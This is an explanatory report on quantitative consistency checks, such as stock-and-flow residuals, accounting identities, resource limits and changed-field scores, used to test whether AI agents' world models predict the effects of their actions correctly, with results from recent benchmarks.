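# Quantitative consistency checks as tests of whether AI agents understand the consequences of their actions

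## Agents, predicted effects and quantities that must balance

A quantitative consistency check tests whether the numbers in a prediction can all be true at once. Suppose an AI system predicts that a shop will pay $600 in cash for some lamps, that the shop's cash will fall by $500, and that no other money will move. At least one of those numbers is wrong, because the shop's cash must fall by the amount it pays. We can tell this without watching the purchase or knowing anything about lamps. Accountants and physicists have used such checks for centuries. Their use on AI is newer, and is motivated by the worry that a system that acts can describe the results of its actions in sensible prose but give amounts that could never occur together.

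*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effect and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Ordinary code called a harness writes the prompts, processes the model's output, calls tools such as a browser or a payment service, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person directing each step.

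Agents like this are now consumer products. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They had previously been available only with a $100 plan. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). If an agent with this access gets an amount wrong, the user may lose money.

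### States, actions and predicted effects

A state is the set of values that describe an environment at one moment. For a small lamp shop it might be: $1,000 in cash, 10 lamps on the shelf that cost $15 each, no debts. An action is something the agent does that may change those values, such as ordering 40 more lamps at $15 and paying at once. The predicted effect is the difference between the state the agent expects afterwards and the state now. Here that is 40 more lamps, $600 less cash, and no change in the debts. (The "no change" is part of the prediction too, and it's easy to forget.)

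Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the standard formal version of this picture, a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment moves from the present state to a next state with some probability, p(next state | present state, action, environment). The same action can turn out differently, for example, if the supplier is out of lamps. The agent often can't see the state directly and instead receives an observation, which may be partial. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action, given the task and the history of observations and actions.

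The rules that quantities must obey apply to the state, but an observation can appear to break them. If the bank's app shows a payment a day late, the shop appears for that day to own both the lamps and the money it spent on them. An agent that treats the app's figure as the true balance will make a bad prediction even if its arithmetic is correct.

### World models

An agent's world model, in the narrow sense, is whatever it uses to predict the next state from the present state and an action. People also use the term far more loosely. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that include video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) apply it to the record an agent maintains of its task, environment, tools and own limits. The narrow sense is enough for checks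 on numbers.

Some agents have an explicit world model, a simulator separate from the part that picks actions. van Duijn and colleagues describe two such agents, WebDreamer and WorldCoder. WebDreamer, a system for shopping and other tasks on websites, lists candidate actions, uses a language model to simulate the result of each, scores the simulated results and carries out the best action. It then plans again from what the site actually shows. In WorldCoder, the language model writes a Python program that computes the next state, and repairs the program until its output is correct. At run time the program, not the language model, predicts the next state.

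The two designs differ greatly in how consistently they handle arithmetic such as a $600 transfer. A program that subtracts $600 from one account and adds $600 to another will do so every time it runs, and if one of its rules is wrong, it will at least be wrong in the same way every time. A simulator that writes its forecast as text has no such guarantee, and may transfer the full $600 in one run but lose $100 of it in another.

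Other agents have no separate simulator, and any world model they have is implicit in the language model that also picks the actions. Text often describes what people did and what happened next, so a model may learn regularities about actions and outcomes as it learns to predict text. Zhu makes this connection precise by treating an agent's run as a sequence of alternating observations and actions. A model trained on such sequences with the single objective of predicting what comes next works as a policy when it predicts the action that follows an observation, and as a world model when it predicts the effect that follows an action.

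But the training objective rewards likely text, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out that implicit models are trained on objectives with no explicit notion of action. Zhu cautiously concludes that a model can predict plausible sequences without having accurately learned what actions do, particularly when the action is unfamiliar or the chain of predictions is long.

Researchers disagree about whether language models contain world models. Some evidence that they can comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they edited that internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *From Word to World* (2025) also reports favourable evidence for language models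 trained further on how text-based environments behave, though their robustness depended on what that training covered. A model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan provides evidence against world models. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) describes the evidence from such closed domains as inconsistent. These were mostly small models trained on a single subject, so the results show what can happen when a network learns to predict, but they don't settle what the largest models of late 2026 contain.

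### Stocks, flows and double entry

A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is an amount that moves during a period. The cash in the till at closing time is a stock; the month's takings are a flow. (Confusingly, shopkeepers also call their goods "stock". Goods on a shelf are a stock in the technical sense as well, but so are a bank balance, a debt and the water in a bath.) One equation ties the two together:

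end amount = start amount + inflows − outflows

If the shop starts March with 10 lamps, receives 40, sells 22 and breaks one, it ends March with 27. If somebody counts the shelf and finds 25, either the count is wrong or two lamps left without being recorded. The equation doesn't show which, and it works only if the list of flows is complete, including breakage. For a stock measured in money, the list must also include price changes, since a house can gain value in a year when nobody buys or sells it.

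Double-entry bookkeeping applies the same discipline to several stocks at once. The bookkeeper records every transaction at least twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. For the lamp order the entries are:

- debit inventory $600 (the shop has more lamps)
- credit cash $600 (the shop has less money)

Debit and credit are just names for the two sides of an entry. A debit increases an asset such as inventory, and a credit decreases one. Before the order, the shop had $1,000 in cash and $150 of lamps. Afterwards it has $400 in cash and $750 of lamps. The total is $1,150 both times. If the shop had agreed to pay later, it would have $1,000 in cash and $750 of lamps, for total assets of $1,750, but it would also owe the supplier $600. Subtracting that debt leaves the same $1,150, which is the owner's equity. In general, assets equal liabilities plus equity.

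Statisticians compile national accounts in this way. In course slides, van de Ven (2022) lists the identities these accounts must satisfy. For each product, total supply equals total demand, and for each kind of transaction, total payments equal total receipts. The second identity can also be used to check an agent's predictions. If an agent predicts that a customer's account will drop by $80 and the merchant's will rise by $90, with no third party involved, the prediction is inconsistent because receipts exceed payments by $10.

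### Three kinds of constraint

A constraint is a rule that quantities must obey whatever the agent does. Three kinds of constraint matter for consistency checks, and a violation means something different for each.

A conservation law says that some physical total stays the same in a closed system. If you pour a kilogram of water from a jug into two bottles without spilling any, the water in the bottles weighs a kilogram. If you then leave the bottles open on a radiator, they get lighter, but this doesn't break the law because water has left the system as vapour. So when a prediction breaks a conservation law, either the predicted outcome is impossible or someone has drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place.

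An accounting identity is an equation that is true by definition, such as "assets equal liabilities plus equity". No event can break it, so an agent's predicted balance sheet must contain a mistake if it doesn't balance. Money in a business isn't conserved the way mass is. When the shop sells a lamp that cost $15 for $25 in cash, its total assets and its equity both rise by $10. A check that required total assets to stay constant would therefore flag every profitable sale as an error.

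Checking an accounting identity can reveal an agent's error only if the agent worked out the terms separately. The UN Statistics Division, in a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international standard for national accounts, describes net worth as a balancing item, which accountants derive from the other entries and can't measure independently of them. An agent that calculates equity the same way, by subtracting liabilities from assets, will produce a balance sheet that balances even if its asset figures are wrong.

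A resource limit is an inequality that bounds what an agent can use. A car with 50 litres of petrol in the tank can't burn 60 before the next filling station. A shop's cash can't fall below zero if it has no overdraft. van Duijn and colleagues treat this kind of knowledge as comparable to knowing that walls are solid. In their example, a financial agent should understand what a negative bank balance leads to. Unlike the other two kinds, a resource limit can depend on arrangements that people make. If the bank agrees to an overdraft of $500, the limit on the shop's balance moves from zero to −$500, and a plan that the old limit ruled out becomes possible but expensive.

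### Right in direction, impossible in amount

A qualitative prediction, such as "buying stock lowers cash", gives only the direction of a change. A quantitative prediction also gives the amount, as in "buying these 40 lamps will lower cash from $1,000 to $400". Anyone who has been in a shop can make the qualitative prediction, and a language model has read many sentences equivalent to it.

Here are three predictions an agent might make for the lamp shop, which starts with $1,000 in cash and $150 of lamps. Every order is paid in cash at $15 a lamp.

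| Order | Predicted cash | Predicted lamps, at cost | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 lamps | $400 | $750 | $1,150 | possible |
| 40 lamps | $500 | $750 | $1,250 | $100 comes from nowhere |
| 80 lamps | −$200 | $1,350 | $1,150 | balances, but the shop can't pay |

In every row, cash goes down and lamps go up, as they should. The second row is still impossible because its two changes don't cancel, and checking directions alone would not reveal this. If we plot the change in cash against the change in the value of the lamps, predictions with the right directions fill a whole quarter of the plane, but the changes cancel only along a single line through that quarter. Almost every prediction with the right directions is therefore off the line. The second row misses by $100, an amount that the literature on such checks calls a residual.

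The third row shows why one constraint isn't enough. Its entries balance, and only the resource limit rules it out. The first row passes both tests but could still be false, because neither test checks the numbers against the world. If the supplier has raised the price to $16 since the agent last checked, the order will cost $640 and the shop will end up with $360.

Language models may be better at predicting the direction of a change than its amount, because the direction is the same in every story about buying things, while the figures in any one purchase may never have appeared together in text before. van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that the language models they studied did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many separate patterns that each cover a narrow range of numbers, rather than with a general method. Agents today can do the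 subtraction with a calculator or keep the shop's books in a spreadsheet, but they still have to know that the $600 comes out of cash, that it comes out once, and that the delivery charge needs an entry as well.

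## What a quantitative consistency check tests

To run a quantitative consistency check, a tester collects a set of predictions from the agent, by asking for them or by reading them from its plan. The tester then picks a constraint that the predictions should satisfy and calculates the residual, the amount by which they miss it. The tester compares the residual with a tolerance, the largest miss that rounding and similar causes could produce. If the residual exceeds the tolerance and the constraint applies, at least one prediction is wrong.

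### The residual

Suppose an agent runs a shop that has $500 in cash and 40 units of its only product. Today the shop will buy 30 units at $6 each and sell 25 at $10 each, all for cash. It will spend $180, take in $250, and end the day with $570 and 45 units.

For stocks such as cash and units, the constraint is the equation that ties stocks to flows, and the residual is:

residual = predicted end − (start + inflows − outflows)

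Suppose that in prediction B the agent gets the purchases and sales right but predicts that the shop will end with $590 and 45 units. Both numbers go up, as they should, but the cash residual is 590 − (500 + 250 − 180) = $20. The residual is positive, so the agent predicted too much cash, but we can't tell from it whether the agent misread a price, forgot part of a payment or added incorrectly.

In prediction C, the agent expects to sell 35 units instead of 25, and so to end with $670 and 35 units left. Both residuals are zero.

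| Prediction | Sales assumed | Cash | Units | Cash residual | Error in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 25 | $570 | 45 | $0 | $0 |
| B | 25 | $590 | 45 | $20 | $20 |
| C | 35 | $670 | 35 | $0 | $100 |

B fails the check and C passes it, although C is much further from the truth.

A little algebra shows how much the check lets through. If the shop sells *s* units, it ends with 320 + 10*s* dollars and 70 − *s* units. Multiply the units by 10, add the dollars, and *s* disappears:

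cash + 10 × units = 1,020

So a tester who doesn't know the sales figure can still catch prediction B, which gives 1,040. But the shop could sell any number of units from 0 to 70, and each of these 71 numbers gives a closing position that fits the equation, though only one of those positions is correct.

The equation would also accept sales of 80 units, which leave the shop with $1,120 and minus 10 units. As with the lamp order that the shop couldn't pay for, only a resource limit rules this out. Its residual is the amount by which the prediction exceeds the limit:

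excess = max(0, amount used − limit)

With 70 units available and 80 sold, the excess is 10. The "max" is there because using less than the limit isn't a violation. A limit has to hold all day, not only at closing time. If the shop had started with $100, it would have ended the day with $170, but it couldn't have paid $180 for the delivery before making any sales.

The flows in the first formula must come from the agent's own prediction. Prediction C has no residual because the calculation uses the agent's own figure of 35 sales. If the tester used the actual figure of 25, the cash residual would be $100, but the calculation would then compare the prediction with what happened, which tests accuracy rather than consistency.

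When a check allows a tolerance, the result also depends on the scale of the residual. *Coherence is not enough* (2026) gives the example of unemployment forecasts, in which the number of unemployed people should equal the unemployment rate times the labour force. A tester can express the residual as a number of people or divide it by the labour force to get a rate. Both are zero in the same cases, but a residual of 1,000 people is 10 percentage points in a district with 10,000 workers and 0.01 points in a country with 10 million. With a tolerance of half a point, the district's forecast fails and the country's passes, whereas with a tolerance of 500 people both fail.

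### Checks across several predictions

A tester can also ask the agent several questions and check whether the answers are consistent. In the simplest case, the parts must sum to the whole. If the agent expects 45 units at closing time, its figures for the shelf and the storeroom must add up to 45. This check works only if the parts don't overlap. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu et al., 2026), a benchmark of investment research, includes a task about Microsoft, whose three reporting segments each include some cloud revenue. An agent that adds cloud revenue as a fourth segment counts it twice.

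A prediction can also have the right total but the wrong parts. An agent that predicts 25 units on the shelf and 20 in the storeroom passes a check on the total even if the true figures are 30 and 15. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) makes the same point for physics. It treats budget checks as coarser versions of a test that compares the rate of change at each state with the rate given by the true dynamics.

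If two sequences of actions lead to the same state, the agent's predictions for them must agree. The shop can buy or sell first, and the agent should predict $570 and 45 units either way. One order for 30 units should also have the same effect as two orders for 15 units each, unless the supplier gives a discount for large orders or charges for each delivery.

An action and its reversal should cancel out unless something is lost in the reversal. If the shop buys 30 units for $180 and returns them all for a full refund, it should be back at $500 and 40 units. With a 10% restocking fee, the shop gets back only $162, so the agent should predict $482, not $500. The tester can still use the check by looking for a loss of exactly $18. Some actions, such as burning fuel, cannot be reversed.

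The agent should predict the same quantity whatever units the question uses. For example, it should predict 57,000 if asked for an amount in cents, and nine if asked for the number of boxes of five.

Finally, an action without effect must change nothing. If the agent orders zero units or checks the bank balance, the shop should still have $500 and 40 units, as long as the rent isn't due in the meantime. A broader version checks that everything an action doesn't affect stays the same. *Dual Exam* (2026), a benchmark with 400 cases for world models that produce images or video, separately checks whether the requested effect occurs and whether the rest of the earlier state is preserved.

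Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Group Actions*, turn three of these rules into a mathematical condition. A model's predictions form a group action if doing nothing changes nothing, an action followed by its inverse restores the starting state, and two actions in a row have the same effect as the single action that combines them. They tested this condition on world models that generate video of what a moving robot would see. One of them, NWM, produced plausible-looking videos but broke all three rules. For example, the view drifted when the robot was supposed to stand still. Extra training that penalised violations reduced NWM's average error across the three rules only from 1.73 to 1.50, on a scale that combines distance and rotation. Some of the remaining error may come from the software that estimated the robot's position from the generated frames.

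A predictor that always repeats the present state, known as a copy baseline, satisfies all three rules. For our shop, it would predict $500 and 40 units whatever the shop bought or sold. If the agent also has to state the flows, the error appears as a nonzero residual, here 500 − (500 + 250 − 180) = −$70. So a set of checks should include at least one that connects the predicted state to the quantities in the action.

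### The origin of label-free checks

All of these checks are label-free, meaning that nobody has to supply the right answer. The idea comes from software testing, where testers often don't know a program's correct output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits Chen with the solution, metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998. The tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks a relation among the outputs.

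Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this to AI systems whose answers people can't grade, because the system is better than any human or because the answer lies in the future. Their definition is:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here the x's are questions, f(x) is the model's answer to a question, P is a relation among the questions, and Q is a relation that the true answers must have whenever P holds. In one of their examples, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win without doing so. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although we can't tell which. For the shop, P holds when all the questions concern the same shop on the same day, and Q is the stock and flow equation.

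Fluri and colleagues started with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning. Yet across 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The failure rate depends heavily on the tolerance, so it means little unless the tester reports the tolerance too. Another check was that Leela's rating should stay the same after it plays its own best move. The researchers ignored small differences in that check, because some uncertainty disappears as a game goes on.

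The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts. Some of the questions concerned quantities that can move only one way, such as the number of people who will have climbed Everest by a given year. On a scale of violation from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored above 0.2 on 16% of these questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 42%. These models are now more than three years old, so the rates are out of date, but two side results are still useful for designing checks. First, when the researchers put exactly the same question to a model four times, randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations. Second, getting better at one check didn't make GPT-4 more consistent in general. When they prompted it to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

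### Constraint consistency as a requirement for world models

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, distinguishes a world model that predicts one step from a simulator that an agent can plan with. The survey requires a simulator's predictions to stay usable over many steps, respond sensibly when the actions change, and obey the governing laws of the domain, which it calls "constraint consistency".

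Consistency requires different things in different domains. In the physical world, energy must be conserved and solid objects can't pass through one another. In software, a program must accept the calls that are predicted for it. The survey also covers social and scientific domains. It has no separate category for accounts and budgets, but it describes its four domains as representative rather than exhaustive.

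Chu and colleagues stress that none of the three requirements implies the others. For example, the copy baseline never creates money or energy, however long it runs, but it does not respond to any action. Prediction B responds to the purchases and sales in the right direction but breaks the equation. The requirements can also conflict, because a model forced too hard to obey the constraints may respond less to actions.

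In the survey's formula, the probability of a sequence of predicted states is proportional to the product of the one-step probabilities and a term φ that measures how well the whole sequence fits the constraints. For a strict constraint, φ is 1 if the sequence satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Scoring the whole sequence matters because spending can look reasonable on each of thirty days and still exceed the month's budget, which checking each day separately would miss. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a related mistake that language models make when they turn a planning problem into equations. They may include the storage limit for each month but leave out the equation that sets this month's stock equal to last month's stock plus deliveries minus sales. Each month's stock then stays within its limit, but March's stock does not depend on February's.

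The survey proposes measuring constraint consistency by the constraint-violation rate. This rate is easy to compare across domains, but it doesn't reflect the size of each violation. A forecast that creates $20 from nothing counts the same as one that creates $20,000, so for money and physical quantities it makes sense to report the residual as well.

### Accuracy, calibration, agreement and obedience

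Prediction C is consistent but inaccurate, and the strongest recent models make predictions like it. Jiang and colleagues tested eleven systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In a task about Tesla, three systems earned every available point for their supporting analysis and none for their forecasts. Jiang and colleagues report that the units, revenue calculations and recommendations were consistent with one another, but that the forecasts for deliveries, revenue and margin were all wrong. The systems had calculated correctly from assumptions that turned out to be false.

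A model can also fail a consistency check and still forecast more accurately than models whose forecasts pass it. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (Johnson, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Forma, a small specialist model trained to forecast company accounts. Forma's forecasts missed the accounting identities by a median of 3.7% of the gross size of the amounts involved. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to forecast the basic items, then calculated the remaining items from the identities, so the completed forecasts satisfied the identities automatically. Forma was still more accurate, explaining 29.9% of the variation in how the items changed, compared with 18.6% for the best language model.

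Johnson and colleagues then adjusted Forma's forecasts in two ways, both of which made every identity hold exactly, with residuals of zero. When they made the largest adjustments to the items that Forma was least sure about, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. When they spread the adjustments evenly in dollars, small items received absurd values, and the forecasts became far worse than assuming the average change for every company.

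*Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls action-state consistency in robot models, but measures it by comparing the predicted view with the camera image after the robot acts. This report calls that accuracy, not consistency. Accuracy can also mislead when little in the scene changes. In some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed attempts scored higher than successful ones because the robot had got stuck, and a nearly motionless scene is easy to predict.

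Calibration concerns stated confidence. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Forma's 80% ranges contained the real value 89.6% of the time, so they were somewhat too wide. The shop equation can't test this, since it contains no probabilities. (Probabilities have consistency rules of their own, and a bookmaker can exploit a forecaster who breaks them with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.)

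Agreement among repeated samples is a separate property. If we ask the agent five times for the closing cash and it answers $590 every time, the agreement is perfect but the residual is still $20. Wang and colleagues measure the two separately. They ran NWM five times from the same starting image with the same actions, and the average gap between the runs grew from 0.65 over 16 frames to 1.52 over 64. A tester who sees a residual should therefore repeat the question before concluding that the error is systematic.

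A consistency check also does not test whether the agent obeys instructions. Suppose the owner tells the agent to keep at least $350 in the till, but the agent buys its 30 units before making any sales and correctly predicts that cash will temporarily fall to $320. The agent passes the check even though it breaks the instruction. An agent can break an owner's instruction but not a resource limit, so when its plan violates an instruction, an accurate prediction should show the violation.

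### False alarms

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) measured the rate of false alarms for language tasks. It ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and a manual review of 937 violations found that only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms occurred because exact rules about language are hard to state. For instance, replacing a word with a synonym can change the right answer. Arithmetic rules are exact, but a tester can still apply them to the wrong numbers.

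Rounding is the most harmless cause. If the agent rounds the start, the inflows, the outflows and the end to the nearest dollar, each is off by at most 50 cents, so the residual can't exceed $2. A $2 tolerance is sensible for the shop, and prediction B is far outside it. The tolerance has to grow with the number of rounded terms, so a check on a thousand transactions needs a larger one.

Hidden flows are more serious. If a customer comes in to pay an old debt of $20, the shop will end the day with $590, and prediction B is right. The $20 residual arises because the tester's list of flows is incomplete. The best defence is to ask the agent for every flow it expects, including those the question didn't mention, before calculating anything.

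The same problem arises whenever a system is open, meaning that things can cross its boundary. *SEAM* (2026) handles this in physical simulations with a residual of the same form as the shop's, which corrects the change in a region's total for what flows across its edges. The software repairs the simulation only when the residual exceeds a threshold. Some quantities shouldn't be in such a check. *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (2026) requires conservation only where the state is a stock and the connection is a flow, and exempts things like commands and warnings. A head office can send the same instruction to ten branches without dividing it among them.

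Real data leave residuals too. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) notes that direct estimates of national accounts inevitably contain discrepancies, so statisticians adjust the raw figures until the identities hold. Some published data still contain discrepancies. In the table of world trade and production behind *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026), one identity is off by an average of 0.53% of gross output across 4,299 entries. A fair check on an agent that forecasts such figures would allow discrepancies at least as large as those in the figures themselves.

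A less obvious false alarm comes from the kind of number the agent reports. Johnson and colleagues point out that medians don't add. Suppose each of two branches independently has a 60% chance of selling nothing tomorrow and a 40% chance of selling 10 units. The median for each branch is 0, but the median for their combined sales is 10, because the chance that neither sells anything is only 36%. An agent that reports these three medians is right about all three but fails the check that the parts must sum to the whole. The tester should ask for averages instead, because they do add (4 + 4 = 8).

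The fault can also lie in how the tester passes the action to the model. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) examines navigation models that received actions in a different format from the one used in training. Those actions, when read in the training format, described a different path from the one the robot had taken. After the researchers corrected the format, the models' predictions followed the true path. Anyone who had scored the earlier predictions without checking the format would have blamed the models for an error in the test.

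## Predicting which values an action changes

Consistency checks need no record of what happened. A tester who has such a record can test the agent more directly by asking it to predict the state after an action and comparing its answer with the true state. Scoring that comparison is difficult because most actions change very little, so a prediction that ignores the action can still match the true state almost everywhere.

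### Why copying looks accurate

*ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from Scratch, a programming language in which children build games and animations out of blocks. The project's state has 496 fields, such as positions, sizes and variables. An action moves a basket towards the edge of the stage and changes six of these fields, including the basket's position. Adding the move to the old position gives 248, but Scratch doesn't let the basket move past the edge of the stage, so it stops at 240.

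A copy baseline, which repeats the old state, gets the other 490 fields right, so its overlap with the true next state is 490/496, or 98.8%. A model that finds all six changes, and whose only mistake is putting the basket at 248, has an overlap of 495/496, or 99.8%. The scores differ by one percentage point, although the copy baseline predicted no effect. A model that got all six changes right but wrongly changed ten other fields would have an overlap of 98.0%, which is worse than copying.

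Copying the previous state as the prediction looks more accurate when the state describes more of the world. If a warehouse tracks 10,000 products and ships one of them, copying still gets the other 9,999 stock levels right.

### The changed-field score

Lin and Zhang's remedy is to give no credit for fields that stayed the same. The model lists the fields that it expects to change, with a new value for each. An entry is correct if the field really changed and the predicted value matches the true one, within a tolerance of a thousandth for positions and other properties of movement. The score is then:

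score = 2 × correct entries / (entries predicted + fields that really changed)

Statisticians call this quantity F1. It combines precision, the share of predicted entries that are correct, with recall, the share of real changes that the model predicted.

Suppose a model lists four changes for the basket example. All four fields change, but the model gives the wrong value for the basket, 248, so only three entries are correct. The score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6), or 60%. The copy baseline lists no changes and scores 0%. The model that listed all six real changes and ten false ones scores 2 × 6 / (16 + 6), or about 55%.

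Lin and Zhang also calculate a version of the score that gives credit for naming the right field, whatever the value. Here the model with four entries scores 80%, losing 20 points because it left out the fence. A tester can therefore distinguish errors about which values change from errors about the size of the change.

The score is undefined when an action changes no fields, so Lin and Zhang report those cases separately, as the share in which the model correctly predicts no change. A model that just copies the old values gets all of these cases right, so neither figure is informative without the other.

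Testers also have to decide what counts as a change. If an agent sets an order's status to "shipped", it can predict the new status without knowing anything about the system, because that status was in its own request. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) therefore leaves out the fields that the action itself wrote and scores only the changes that the system's rules made in response. When those fields were counted, the recall of one model, Gemma-4-31B, fell by about 48 points because the model hadn't repeated its own input.

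### Text games in 2024

An earlier benchmark, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, dealt with copying by separating actions that change something from those that don't. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They collected 76,369 transitions from 31 small text games about science and everyday tasks, and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of the transitions. GPT-4 received the current state and an action, and in most versions of the test it also received a description of the game's rules.

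GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the transitions in which something changed. The rules helped less than one might expect, since GPT-4 predicted 54.1% without them.

GPT-4 predicted the direct effects of an action much better than the changes the game then made on its own. If the player turns on a sink, for example, the direct effect is that the sink is on, and the game then fills the cup in it. In the best conditions, GPT-4 got 77.1% of the direct effects right but only 49.7% of the game's own changes. It handled most simple true-or-false properties well. Its errors were mostly in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature, where it either gave a wrong value or left the old one unchanged.

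Four of the researchers tried the task and got 80% right, compared with about 50% for GPT-4. The comparison somewhat favors people, because it used the five games where GPT-4 had been worst at predicting direct effects.

Wang and colleagues also calculated, but did not test, what would happen if a simulator with 59.9% accuracy had to build on its own predictions. After ten steps, the chance that everything was still right would be 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected.

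### ScratchWorld's results

ScratchWorld tests models from 2026, which are much newer than GPT-4. Lin and Zhang obtained the answers to its 892 questions by running each project in a fixed version of Scratch's own interpreter, the program that executes the blocks. They kept a question only if a second run gave the same result, so each one has a single correct answer. Some questions come from 14 real projects, and others come from projects that the researchers generated to exercise one of ten simple mechanisms.

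In the main test, a model receives the current state and the action but not the project's program, so it has to predict from the state what an action such as pressing a key will do. In a second version, the model also receives the program.

| Predictor | Changed-field score, generated projects | Changed-field score, real projects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy baseline | 0% | 0% |
| Simple fixed rule for each action | 10.3% | 0% |
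| Best of seven models, program hidden | 30.0% | 0% |
| Best of seven models, program shown | 55.4% | not tested |
| Scratch's interpreter | 100% | 100% |

With the program hidden, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0%, Kimi K3 27.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 14.0%. The other four models scored 5% or less, below the simple fixed rule. All seven lost points by naming the wrong fields or missing the right ones, but only Claude Opus 5 also gave wrong values for fields it had named correctly. On real projects, none of the models got any value right, and only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ever named a field that changed.

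The copy baseline overlapped with the true state by 91.4%. Lin and Zhang measured this on 93 longer sequences of actions, while the 0% changed-field score comes from single actions. The contrast still shows that overlap is a lenient measure, but the size of the gap isn't meaningful because the two figures come from different questions.

A bigger weakness is that only 17 of the single-action questions on generated projects involve any change. Claude Opus 5's published precision and recall match nine correct entries out of 27 predicted and 33 real changes. One more correct entry would raise its score by about three points. The gap between the top two models is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between every model and the interpreter is far too large to be due to chance.

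The researchers also gave two models general tools for running commands and handling files. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.0% to 36.9%, or three more correct entries, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 14.0% to 10.5%, or one fewer. These tools included neither the project's program nor Scratch's interpreter. An agent with both could run the action and read off the answer, so ScratchWorld measures what models can predict without running the action. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% at its second-highest reasoning setting and 14.0% at its highest.

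Models also differed in how readily they predicted change. In one set of questions, Lin and Zhang altered part of a sequence, such as a starting position or a threshold, and asked for the new outcome. Kimi K3 had the highest changed-field score, 40.4%, but recognised only 37.0% of the cases in which no listed field changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash recognised all of those cases but had a changed-field score of 19.7%. These models make opposite mistakes, which an average of the two figures would hide.

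Over sequences of actions, the errors were concentrated in values that aren't visible on the screen, such as variables and lists. From two actions to twenty, the models' average accuracy fell by 6.9 points on the whole state and by 14.2 points on hidden values. Overlap after twenty actions was still between 88% and 95%, close to the score for copying on the other set of sequences.

### Side effects in business software

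In business software, one change often sets off others. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform for managing things like IT requests, equipment and staff accounts. The environment contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, small programs that start when certain data change, and agents can't see any of them.

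One of the researchers' examples chains two workflows. Suppose an employee has clearance level 3 and holds three assets, such as laptops. An agent has to assign two more, D and E, which both require level 3. Assigning D gives the employee a fourth asset, and a workflow lowers the clearance of anyone who has more than three, so the employee drops to level 2. That change starts another workflow, which removes every asset that requires a higher level, including D. When the agent then assigns E, it breaks the rule that nobody may receive an asset above their clearance, but it sees only two messages reporting success.

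Gupta and colleagues tested whether models could predict such effects. The models received up to five actions and had to list every resulting change in the database. An entry counted only if the table, column, old value and new value were all exactly right. Each list's score was the number of entries it shared with the true list, divided by the number of distinct entries in the two lists combined. Models got no credit for copying unchanged values, because the true list included only changes.

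GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. The models rarely got a complete list right, averaging between 5.4% and 8.6%. These lists can be long. In one published example, updating a single incident report caused 88 changes in four tables.

In a separate test, agents attempted 50 tasks of about 13 steps each. Some agents saw only their tools' ordinary responses, while others also saw a log of every database change after each action. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal, and the share in which it did so without violating a constraint.

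| Model | Goal reached, tool responses | Goal reached and no violation, tool responses | Goal reached, change logs | Goal reached and no violation, change logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
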